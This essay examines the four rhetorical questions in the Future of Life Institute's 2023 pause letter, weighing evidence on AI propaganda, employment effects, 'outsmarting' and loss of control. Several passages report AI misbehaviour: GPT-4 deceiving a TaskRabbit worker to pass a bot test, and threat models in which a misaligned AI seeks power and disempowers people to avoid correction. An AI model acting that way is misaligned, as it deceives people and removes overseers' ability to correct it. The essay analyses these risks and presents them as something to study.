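# The four questions in the 2023 "Pause Giant AI Experiments" letter, and its "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"

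## The letter and what its four questions ask

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, wrote and published "Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter" in March 2023. In it, FLI asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text how to produce more of it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released it about a week before 22 March, the date printed on the letter. The signing became public a little later. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by the Quebec research institute Mila, gives 29 March as the day Mila's founder and the others co-signed. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, but the pause never happened. Most of the argument at the time was about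 whether to pause, but four questions in the letter's second paragraph, which set out FLI's fears, drew criticism of their own.

### The wording

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) poses four questions in a row (italics in the original). The first is about information: "*Should* we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" The second is about work: "*Should* we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" The third is "*Should* we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?" The fourth is the broadest: "*Should* we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

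The italics on "should" contrast it with "can" and "will", so the questions read as being about what people ought to choose, with technical feasibility more or less granted. They begin with propaganda and lost jobs, which were familiar worries in 2023, and then move to the displacement of humanity, which many readers associated with films. Josh Bernoff, a writer and former technology analyst who went through the letter line by line, called the sequence a "litany of increasingly alarming rhetorical questions" in *Don't be fooled. The call to pause AI research is purely symbolic*, and answered the last one with "Gee, I dunno, should we?"

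### Who wrote it

According to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published on 31 March 2023, FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several organisations that work on AI. Bengio is a Turing Award winner, and Russell is a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign.

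Others named an author more freely. Jim Samuel's *Response to the March 2023 'Pause Giant AI Experiments'* (2023), a preprint dated 29 March, credits the letter to Bengio in its full title. Six months later, the news site Semafor headlined its interview with FLI's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). Both men had a hand in the letter, but the FAQ names no author for any single line, so it is not known who put together the four verbs in the third question.

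Online searches also found no earlier use of "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", though they could easily have missed a speech or an out-of-print book. Two of the verbs had appeared separately. A Gizmodo article, which must predate the letter because it includes a forecast of robot sales for 2015 to 2017, described a tipping point at which robots would "outnumber us". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge advertised a talk by Tegmark on his book *Life 3.0* by asking what happens once machines "outsmart us at all tasks". The underlying idea is older. Tegmark told Albergotti that Alan Turing had said in 1951 that people should expect to lose control to machines once the machines outsmarted them. FLI may well have coined the phrase by combining familiar wording, although few people use "obsolete" as a verb outside engineering and business.

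### What a reader grants by answering

FLI wrote that contemporary AI systems are "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and that for this reason "we must ask ourselves" the four questions. A footnote supports this claim with two reports on GPT-4. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, describes early experiments with the model. The other is OpenAI's own technical report. Critics disputed the "human-competitive" claim from the start. The paragraph has no other footnotes, even for the four outcomes, although the reading list attached to the letter's opening sentence includes works on the labour market, the social harms of language models and the control of advanced AI.

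The statement gives a reason to ask these questions in 2023, since a program that could not compete with a person at anything would threaten no one's job. But it supports some of the questions better than others. A system that is only becoming competitive with people is some way short of one that outsmarts them, and a sceptic would want that gap explained.

All four questions are rhetorical. FLI never wrote down the answer it expected, but the obvious one is "no", since hardly anyone will defend propaganda or losing control of civilization. If a writer states that AI will replace humanity, a reader can reply "how do you know?", whereas a reader faced with a question is busy answering it and tends to regard the answer as his or her own. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a later essay against building AI that surpasses people across the board, presents the same worries as statements. It reports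 that large majorities do not want AI that will replace them in their jobs, fill their "information commons with non-human content" and perhaps one day "disempower or replace their species". That is a claim about public opinion, so a doubter can ask for the polling evidence.

A question can also contain assumptions, which linguists call presuppositions. Anyone who answers yes or no accepts them. For example, someone who gives either answer to "Should the council repair the bridge?" accepts that there is a bridge, that it needs repair and that the council could do the work. Someone who thinks the bridge is sound has to reject the question, which is harder than answering it and sounds evasive.

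All four of FLI's questions presuppose that "we" have a choice. Many people in 2023 talked about advanced AI as something that would arrive whatever anyone did, and Tegmark complained to Albergotti about the "disturbing defeatism" of saying that superintelligence is inevitable and will replace people. FLI rejected that view by asking whether we *should* do these things. But FLI didn't specify who "we" are. A few thousand engineers would develop the nonhuman minds, employers would automate the jobs, and the civilization at stake belongs to everyone.

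The particular presuppositions differ:

- **Propaganda.** A reader who answers grants that machines can produce untruth in such volume that it would "flood" the channels, and that somebody is in a position to let them or stop them. The machines do the flooding in this sentence. The people who would order the propaganda and post it are missing.
- **Jobs.** Here the reader grants that automating every job is possible, at least in time, and that some jobs are fulfilling. The phrase "including the fulfilling ones" also hints that automating the dull ones might be no great loss.
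- **Nonhuman minds.** The reader grants that engineers could build a mind. In the preceding paragraph FLI had already said that laboratories were racing to build "ever more powerful digital minds", so by this point the word may pass unnoticed.
- **Loss of control.** One can lose only what one has, so the reader grants that humanity controls its civilization now. A historian of wars and financial crises might want to argue about that.

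In the third question, "might eventually" qualifies the four verbs but not "nonhuman minds", so FLI gave no date and did not predict that the minds would replace anyone. This makes the question very hard to fault on the facts, because an opponent would have to show that the outcome could never happen. Taken literally, the hedge also means that anyone who answers "no" rules out building any nonhuman mind with any chance, however small or remote, of outnumbering, outsmarting, obsoleting and replacing people.

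Answering "no" to the jobs question, by contrast, commits a person to almost nothing, because someone can reject automating *all* the jobs and still be content to automate nine in ten. The word "risk" in the last question works like "might": anyone who answers "no" literally is rejecting any risk at all. FLI cannot have meant that, since two sentences later it asked only for risks to be "manageable". The sensible reading is something like "should we run a serious risk of losing control without knowing how to contain it?" Most people would still say no, but they would now have to judge how serious the risk is without any help from the question.

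### From four answers to a pause

Directly after the questions, FLI wrote, "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." This is a little at odds with the questions, whose rhetoric depends on the answers being obvious. Obvious answers would leave little to decide, so it would hardly matter who decided, whereas a public with a real choice might answer some of the questions with "yes", or with "some of the jobs, and slowly". FLI probably wanted both to hint strongly at the answer and to give the public a democratic say over it.

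Bernoff objected to the word "delegated", asking "Who delegated them?" He argued that nobody had, and that technology executives make these decisions because no legislation stops them. That is fair as a description, though legislators who pass no law have in effect left the matter to the companies, which is close to what FLI was complaining about. More strangely, FLI addressed its demand to the laboratories first, which left the first and most important decision to the unelected tech leaders themselves. Governments were to step in with a moratorium only if a pause did not come quickly.

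*Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of why experts signed, identifies the next sentence as the letter's thesis, and FLI printed it in bold. In it, FLI wrote that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and that people can manage the risks. FLI added that this confidence must be well justified and grow with the size of a system's possible effects. This puts the burden of proof on developers, which does not follow from the four questions. A person can oppose propaganda and human obsolescence and still think that developers may go ahead until someone shows a specific danger, as they do with most software.

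The condition also requires more than the pause would provide. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who was glad of the letter on balance, worried in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that the condition was close to a de facto ban, because no new technology with wide social effects could be proven in advance to have a net benefit. He would have required certainty that developers could contain a system and that it posed no existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or future), and left other harms to risk assessments published before release. If his reading is right, the condition supports stopping until the required confidence exists, however long that takes. This is consistent with a pause of "at least" six months, but it doesn't explain why the minimum should be six months.

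Answering "no" to all four questions is not enough to justify the pause. This is clearest for propaganda. According to FLI's FAQ, the pause would not affect systems already on the market, so GPT-4 would have kept writing whatever its users wanted, true or false. Employers could likewise have spent the six months automating jobs with the models they had. Only the questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control concern future, stronger systems, and therefore training. Mowshowitz regretted that the letter mixed the two kinds of worry, but thought the mixing was deliberate, because a halt in training was the one readily available step that could help prepare for dealing with both.

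To get from "no" to the demand, then, a reader has to add several premises:

1. Training systems beyond GPT-4 makes the bad outcomes more likely, and training is a good place to intervene.
2. The danger is near enough that the halt has to come now.
3. People can do something useful in six months that lowers the danger afterwards.
4. Enough laboratories would comply, and nobody outside the pause would simply take their place.
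5. The benefits lost by waiting are smaller than the harm avoided, and no cheaper measure would do as well.

FLI and its sympathisers argued for most of these, though often outside the paragraph with the questions. Mowshowitz makes the best case for focusing on training: a large training run is slow and expensive and needs specialised equipment, so others can see it and limit it, while a small group could carry out nearly every later step alone. The timing is much less well supported. FLI quoted an OpenAI statement that "at some point" it may be important to have independent review before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now." The letter gives little reason why that point was March 2023, beyond the "human-competitive" claim and the complaint about a race between laboratories. Mowshowitz saw little chance that the next model would threaten humanity's existence. He still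 favoured starting early, arguing that laboratories that have never cooperated on something small are unlikely to do so when the stakes are high.

Akhil (2023), in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, summarized the key message as "Our societies need time to adapt" and listed tasks for the pause, such as designing safety standards and building the capacity to audit new models. These tasks probably fill the most important gap in the argument, because they turn the questions from a list of things to forbid into a list of things to prepare for. FLI admits in its FAQ that the necessary governance would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and also argues there that six months is too short for any rival to catch up. Bernoff thought compliance was hopeless, given the money at stake. FLI's answer to concerns about the downside of pausing was the "AI summer" of the letter's last paragraph,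 a period in which society enjoys the systems it already has. That is a reasonable reply for a six-month delay but a much weaker one for the open-ended wait that the bolded condition seems to require.

In September 2023 Tegmark told Albergotti that people had a great deal of "pent up anxiety" about AI but kept it to themselves for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers". His key goal had been to make them "feel safe having the conversation" about whether to slow down, and the weakness of the inference matters less for that goal. He said he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause".

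Tegmark gave this account after six months without a pause, when it was also the most comfortable one to give. FLI's FAQ, written in the week of the uproar, puts more emphasis on the demand for a pause, describing FLI's "central hope" that the companies would pause and use the time to coordinate. The two accounts are compatible, since FLI could hope for a pause without expecting one. The questions suit the aim Tegmark described, since anyone can discuss them without knowing what a training run is. He was pleased that people from far outside AI had begun to say that "tech bros" should not decide the future, which closely resembles the letter's line about unelected tech leaders.

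## Propaganda and jobs: the first two questions

A language model can write a passable news article in seconds for almost nothing. Before these models, anyone who wanted thousands of false articles or comments had to pay people to write them, which limited how much propaganda a small group could produce. The first question in the Future of Life Institute's letter reflects the fear that this limit has gone, and that readers will either believe what they see or stop believing anything. Later in the letter, the institute asked for watermarking and "provenance" systems to help people tell real content from synthetic, and for institutions that could cope with disruption to democracy. Emily Bender, a linguist who attacked the letter, approved of only the first of its four questions.

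The second question raises two fears. People who lose their jobs lose their income, and they may also lose work they cared about. A government could in principle replace the income.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's reply

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, answered the questions in order in a March 2023 post in the AI Snake Oil newsletter, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed with FLI that misinformation, effects on labour and safety were three of the main risks of AI, but objected that FLI had picked a speculative version of each risk and ignored the version already hurting people.

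On propaganda, they considered a flood of deliberate disinformation the speculative harm. Writing a falsehood is easy, they argued, but getting it in front of people is hard. They had seen no prominent disinformation campaign that used a language model, even though models good enough to write disinformation had been openly available for a while. They thought the real harm came from carelessness, because language models produce plausible statements that may be false and people tend to over-rely on automated systems (automation bias). For example, they cited CNET, a technology site that used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. They also thought that worrying about malicious users gave companies an excuse for secrecy, and noted that OpenAI had used it to justify disclosing so little about GPT-4.

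On jobs, Kapoor and Narayanan accused FLI of "criti-hype", criticism that spreads the exaggerated claims of a technology's makers. FLI had taken the "human-competitive" claim from OpenAI's paper, and much of the excitement about GPT-4 came from its scores on the bar exam and the US medical licensing exam. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that a test designed for people is a poor measure of how useful a model is at work. They saw the harm as a shift of power from workers to a few companies. Makers of image generators had used artists' work without paying or crediting them, and the workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT had earned less than two dollars an hour. Kapoor and Narayanan suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts.

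They answered the third and fourth questions briefly and together. They accepted that someone should think about the long-term effects of AI, but said that fears shaped by science fiction had taken attention and resources from security problems in existing products. Users had already got nearly every chatbot on the market to reveal confidential details. Even with existing models, an assistant with access to someone's email could leak personal data or even help spread a worm.

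Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that pausing new training would do nothing about the harms of models already deployed. They thought FLI had borrowed its approach from nuclear weapons and human cloning, where containment is feasible because the technology is expensive and few people can use it. Language models were far cheaper, and a compressed 4-gigabyte model roughly in the class of GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 laptop. They preferred product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for a search engine and a medical app.

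The point about deployed models is correct, but the laptop example is weaker, since FLI wanted to stop only models *more* powerful than GPT-4, which no one could train on a laptop. Kapoor and Narayanan also headed their section on jobs with the claim that language models "will obsolete all jobs", but FLI had asked whether people should automate all the jobs, which is different from predicting that GPT-4 would do it. The criti-hype charge depends on the claim about capabilities being exaggerated. That was reasonable to say about GPT-4 and real jobs, but models have improved a great deal since, and a warning about a capability is no longer hype once models have it.

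The "speculative" and "real" risks also overlap. FLI asked about "propaganda *and untruth*", which includes CNET's 41 faulty articles of financial advice. FLI's first footnote and Kapoor and Narayanan's list of further reading both include Bender and colleagues' paper on "stochastic parrots" and a survey of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues.

### Is distribution the hard part?

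Kapoor and Narayanan's claim about distribution can be tested, because a campaign can fail at several points. Someone has to write the falsehood, place it where people will see it, and get them to believe it and pass it on. A language model makes the writing easier. If they are right, campaigns that use AI should produce a lot of material but reach few people, unless they have another way of finding an audience.

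OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two relevant campaigns. One was Russian and aimed mainly at damaging Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the campaign's operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. The operators also ran a fake research centre with local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians and seem to have written much of the centre's published material themselves.

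The Russians' most successful trick hardly needed AI, since anyone can forge an email to a school without a language model. They posed as an education authority in Peru and got some schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A Polish news report about one event then drew a response from a member of the European Parliament. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign reaches into public discussion, the first it had disrupted at that level (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). Yet the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their bosses, in which they sometimes took credit for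 things they had not done.

The Iranian campaign comes closer to a controlled comparison because the same operators used the same chatbot for both articles and social media comments. They invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict to editors, and they generated the comments in batches. Antoniuk reports that nearly 100 articles appeared across about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers, while the comments got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Across the 30 covert operations OpenAI had exposed in two and a half years, those that got into real media also tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

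This mostly supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. The Iranians achieved almost nothing with easily produced text alone, and did better when they reached someone else's audience. But the articles also expose a weakness in the argument, which treats writing and distribution as separate problems. When an editor decides what gets distributed, better writing helps a text reach readers. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have struggled much more with this a few years earlier.

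OpenAI can catch only people who use its own products. A careful operator could run an open model on private machines and leave no account to ban. The scale measures how far a story travelled, which is weak evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

### The flood without the propaganda

Most synthetic content has nothing to do with governments. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. Those tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85 percent of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, with plays faked to collect royalties. So a large supply of synthetic content doesn't necessarily attract a large audience.

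But that share is low partly because Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations, and a platform that didn't would probably see more listening. The music seems to be reaching people elsewhere. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one AI-generated track in their playlists, although 74 percent of streaming users surveyed thought they had none. One track isn't much, but the gap suggests that people are poor judges of their own exposure.

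The supply of written material has risen similarly. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four web pages that a crawler could reach contained text that AI had written or edited (the 95 percent interval runs from 22.9 to 24.4 percent). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The estimate counts pages, many of which may have no readers. It also includes honest pages whose writers used AI to tidy their prose, so the share of pages containing machine-made untruth is at most one in four and probably much lower.

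By March 2026, NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, and the AI-detection firm Pangram Labs had found more than 3,000 "AI content farms", sites that mass-produce often inaccurate articles to earn advertising money or spread propaganda. The Decoder reported that the number had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month.

The newspaper figures are more relevant to the CNET example. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used Pangram's detector on 186,000 online articles from 1,500 American papers in the summer of 2025 and flagged about 9 percent as partly or wholly AI-generated. Flagged articles were 8.2 times more likely than human-written ones to contain invented claims. When the researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand, they found no disclosure of AI use in 96.5 percent of them. Detectors make mistakes.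 Small local papers also used AI more, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from thinly staffed newsrooms.

Still, Kapoor and Narayanan's distribution bottleneck protects the public only from outsiders who can write but can't reach readers. It doesn't protect against a trusted newspaper that already has readers and stops checking what it publishes. They were right to worry more about carelessness than about malice. FLI was right that machines would produce a flood, although much more of it seems to come from spammers, fraudsters and busy editors than from propagandists.

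### Why "including the fulfilling ones"

Tegmark explained the phrase to the podcaster Lex Fridman in April 2023. He was happy for machines to take over dangerous and dull work, but wanted people to keep the work they find meaningful. On this view, the question is which jobs to automate, and the answer should not be all of them.

Tegmark's principle that machines should do the unpleasant work is attractive, but nobody is in charge of applying it. Employers automate tasks when it saves money, whether or not workers enjoy them. A dull job may also be someone's only income, and people disagree about what is dull. The AI industry has also created unpleasant work for people, such as filtering toxic content for ChatGPT.

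FLI's reading list included *GPTs are GPTs*, a March 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI. The title means that generative pre-trained transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose technologies, like electricity. The paper used a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. People and GPT-4 judged whether a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time each task took without loss of quality. The paper called such tasks "exposed" and estimated that about 80 percent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and that about 19 percent had at least half.

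Those 2023 figures measure exposure, which means that a tool could speed up a task, though people have often misread them as forecasts of job losses. If translators work twice as fast, an agency might employ half as many, or it might cut prices and sell twice as much translation. Eloundou and colleagues didn't predict which would happen or when. Exposure was high for writers and mathematicians and absent for dishwashers and stonemasons. That ranking should have worried Tegmark more than the totals, because it meant language models would affect many of the jobs people choose for love before much of the drudgery.

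### What has happened to employment

The best-known evidence of harm is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published in August 2025 by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to follow employment by age and occupation. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with the tasks.

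A plausible explanation is that models are good at textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn on the job. But around late 2022, interest rates also rose sharply, technology companies reversed their pandemic hiring, and a change in US tax law made software development more expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing workers within the same company, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole company equally. They still found the pattern when they left out technology firms. Neither check rules out a shock that falls mainly on junior office staff everywhere, and companies short of money tend to stop hiring beginners first.

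Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini at Harvard studied the same question from the employers' side in 2025, using data on about 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as adopting generative AI if it advertised for people to integrate it. From early 2023, junior employment at those firms fell relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer beginners, while senior employment showed no such fall. This fits the Stanford result, although firms that rush to adopt AI may also be reorganising in other ways.

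Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot use was common, but workers reported saving only about 3 percent of their time. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1 percent. The Yale Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the overall mix of occupations in the United States had changed only slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet arrived. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but some tentative signs of slower hiring of young people.

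These results conflict less than they seem to. A firm that stops recruiting graduates doesn't cut anyone's pay or hours, and a fall in employment among people in their early twenties barely changes a national average. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to enter some exposed occupations, but there is little sign of wider job losses. The 2025 studies all use data from the first three years after ChatGPT's release, so they show little about the effect of later and much stronger models.

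None of this comes close to automating *all* the jobs. A 13 percent relative fall in employment for one age group in the most exposed occupations is serious for the people involved, but it is a tiny part of total employment. To automate everything, developers would need systems that could do any work, including manual work, as well as a person and more cheaply. Customers would also have to stop caring whether a human taught their children or nursed their parents. Payroll records can't show whether that will happen, because it depends on machines that did not exist when the data were collected.

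## Nonhuman minds and loss of control: the third and fourth questions

The third question is about machines that could do any work a person can. Each verb in "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" is a separate claim, and one can be true without the others. For example, ants outnumber people but are not smarter than them.

### The four verbs

"Outnumber" is the easiest to defend. Each person takes about twenty years to raise and educate, whereas developers train a language model once and can then run as many copies as they have computers for. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learning from a token takes roughly three times as much computation as writing one. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the same computers could have written about 47 trillion in the time it took to train the model. A person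 who talked without stopping at 150 words a minute would produce about 20 million tokens in ten weeks. If the training took about that long, Meta's computers could have produced as much text as more than two million such people.

The real number would be lower, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. Two million copies of one model are also quite unlike two million people, because they share the same knowledge and blind spots and stop when someone turns off the power. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, expects superintelligent systems to be more formidable. He argues in *Keep the Future Human* that they could run hundreds of times faster than people and form larger and more effective groups.

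"Outsmart" is harder to define. The word suggests a contest in which one side foresees what the other will do and finds a move the other missed. A calculator doesn't outsmart anyone, though it is better than everyone at arithmetic. Chess programs do outsmart people, but only at chess. To outsmart "us", a machine would have to win at the things people use to run the world and defend themselves, such as planning, persuasion and computer security, while people were trying to stop it, though it wouldn't have to be better at everything. The FAQ from the Future of Life Institute includes one small example from 2023, in which GPT-4, after suitable prompting, tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep bots out.

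"Obsolete" is about what happens to people when nobody needs them. Tegmark argued that the powerful rarely treat a group well once they have no use for it, and gave horses as an example. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 but only about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had taken over their work, even though nobody had anything against horses. The analogy is weaker than it looks because people, unlike horses, can vote and own the machines that replace them. Rich countries treat pensioners fairly well although most no longer work, partly because pensioners vote and partly because their children love them. But rulers who live off oil instead of taxes have often cared less about what their citizens want, and machines that did all the work might also free a government from depending on its citizens.

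"Replace" could mean extinction. It could also mean that people live on, perhaps comfortably, while machines make the decisions. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Elon Musk, who signed the letter, has long predicted that superintelligence will make people "like pet Labradors". Or it could mean that people accept machines as their heirs, much as parents expect their children to outlive them. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote hopefully of such "mind children" in the 1980s. FLI didn't specify which it meant, and someone could reasonably dread the first, tolerate the second and welcome the third.

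### Turing's argument

The fourth question follows from the third if being outsmarted leads to losing control. For this step Tegmark relied on Alan Turing, and he told Albergotti that nobody had convincingly refuted Turing's argument. Turing made it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were possible. He thought they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

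So Tegmark reported the conclusion fairly. But Turing did not explain why cleverer machines would want control, or how they would get it from people who could unplug them. In another broadcast that year he mentioned turning off the power "at strategic moments", but said only that people would still feel humbled. He also put the danger within the next thousand years, which makes it less urgent than a six-month pause suggests. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the prediction as "comic-strip stuff", and other scholars read it as satire. Turing made similar remarks year after year, so he probably meant the prediction at least half seriously.

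He also said that the machines would take control in the way described in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. In the novel, people come to depend on machines so heavily that, without any revolt, "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". The Erewhonians respond by destroying most of their machinery.

Two works on FLI's reading list explain what Turing left out. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) contrasts ordinary accidents with machines that pursue their own objectives. Contamination may be hard to clean up, but it isn't *trying* to spread, whereas a capable system with the wrong objective might try to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any objective. Enough such failures could leave people permanently without power. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo and colleagues (2022) add that people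 would try to disable or correct a misaligned system (one whose goals conflict with theirs), which gives the system a reason to disempower them first. They also mention a route closer to Butler's, in which companies and governments gradually cede control because machines are more efficient and nobody wants to fall behind competitors.

This is a better argument than Turing's, but it needs more premises. The machines must have goals that extend well beyond their immediate task, and developers must have failed to give them the right ones. Very clever machines could leave people in charge if developers knew how to give them the right goals reliably, but FLI worried that nobody did.

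### The critics

Emily Bender had welcomed the question about propaganda, but in a Twitter thread she called the rest "unhinged #AIhype". FLI had complained that not even the new models' creators could reliably control them. Bender replied that the creators could, by not offering the models to the public as a source of information.

FLI had cited the "stochastic parrots" paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell to support its claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks. The paper argues that a language model strings together likely words without any grasp of what they mean. The four replied within days. They liked some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI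 pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they wrote that the harms of AI are already here and follow from what people and corporations do. They added that talk of minds "misattributes agency" and that accountability belongs to the builders.

That objection is more durable than the charge of hype because it doesn't depend on how capable the models are. If a chatbot ruins someone, the company that released it should not be able to blame the chatbot. But a company can be responsible for a system that has agency of its own, just as an owner is liable when a dog decides to bite. The objection also applies at least as well to the question Bender liked, about letting machines flood our information channels.

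Margaret Mitchell objected to the letter's presuppositions in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, complaining that it was "treating a lot of questionable ideas as a given". She added that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people didn't have. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whom FLI had cited, said AI could worsen threats such as climate change and nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. The writer Per Axbom objected to the four verbs themselves in *Why that open letter urging an AI development pause is problematic*, accusing FLI of fearmongering and of boosting the idea that machines are sentient. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly objected that science-fiction fears distract from security flaws. Tegmark told Reuters that a citation meant only that the researcher endorsed the sentence it was attached to, but Bender and her colleagues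 probably didn't endorse even that sentence.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had a narrower reason for not signing. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, she objected that FLI had presented the "human-competitive" claim as an accepted fact based on a paper by Microsoft researchers. Outsiders could not repeat the paper's experiments because they lacked access to the version of GPT-4 it used and to the model's training data. She agreed that developers should make existing systems safer and more transparent, but she thought "powerful digital minds" was a serious overstatement and did not want to add to the hype by signing.

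FLI replied to such critics in its FAQ, arguing that existing systems were already human-competitive at many tasks and that no natural law prevents machines from matching the best people at almost everything. It acknowledged that it might be wrong, but said the implications would be profound if it was right. It also called present harms such as discrimination and misinformation "deeply concerning" and said people could work on both these and future risks. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety and another of the researchers FLI cited, told Reuters that it was sensible to consider "black swan" events, which seem unlikely but would be devastating.

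Hendrycks is right that an unlikely disaster can deserve attention, since people insure houses that will probably never burn down. But his point doesn't show how much attention such a disaster deserves, and a critic can invent any number of them. FLI needed some evidence that this one was likely enough to justify stopping. Its answer about present harms is fair in principle, but FLI gave most of the letter's limited space to the training of future systems.

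Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, refused to sign because he thought the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was "asking for too little". In an essay for *Time* he wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs, with no exceptions for their own militaries, and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Like Melanie Mitchell, he disliked the term "human-competitive", but his reason was that he thought the danger lay in AI smarter than humans. If he was right about the risk, a six-month pause was far too short. FLI later moved somewhat closer to his position, calling in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence.

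### What the machines can do now

By late 2026 "human-competitive" is no longer much of an exaggeration. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software, so this doesn't mean that a model could replace an engineer for three days, and it is even weaker evidence about jobs such as nursing.

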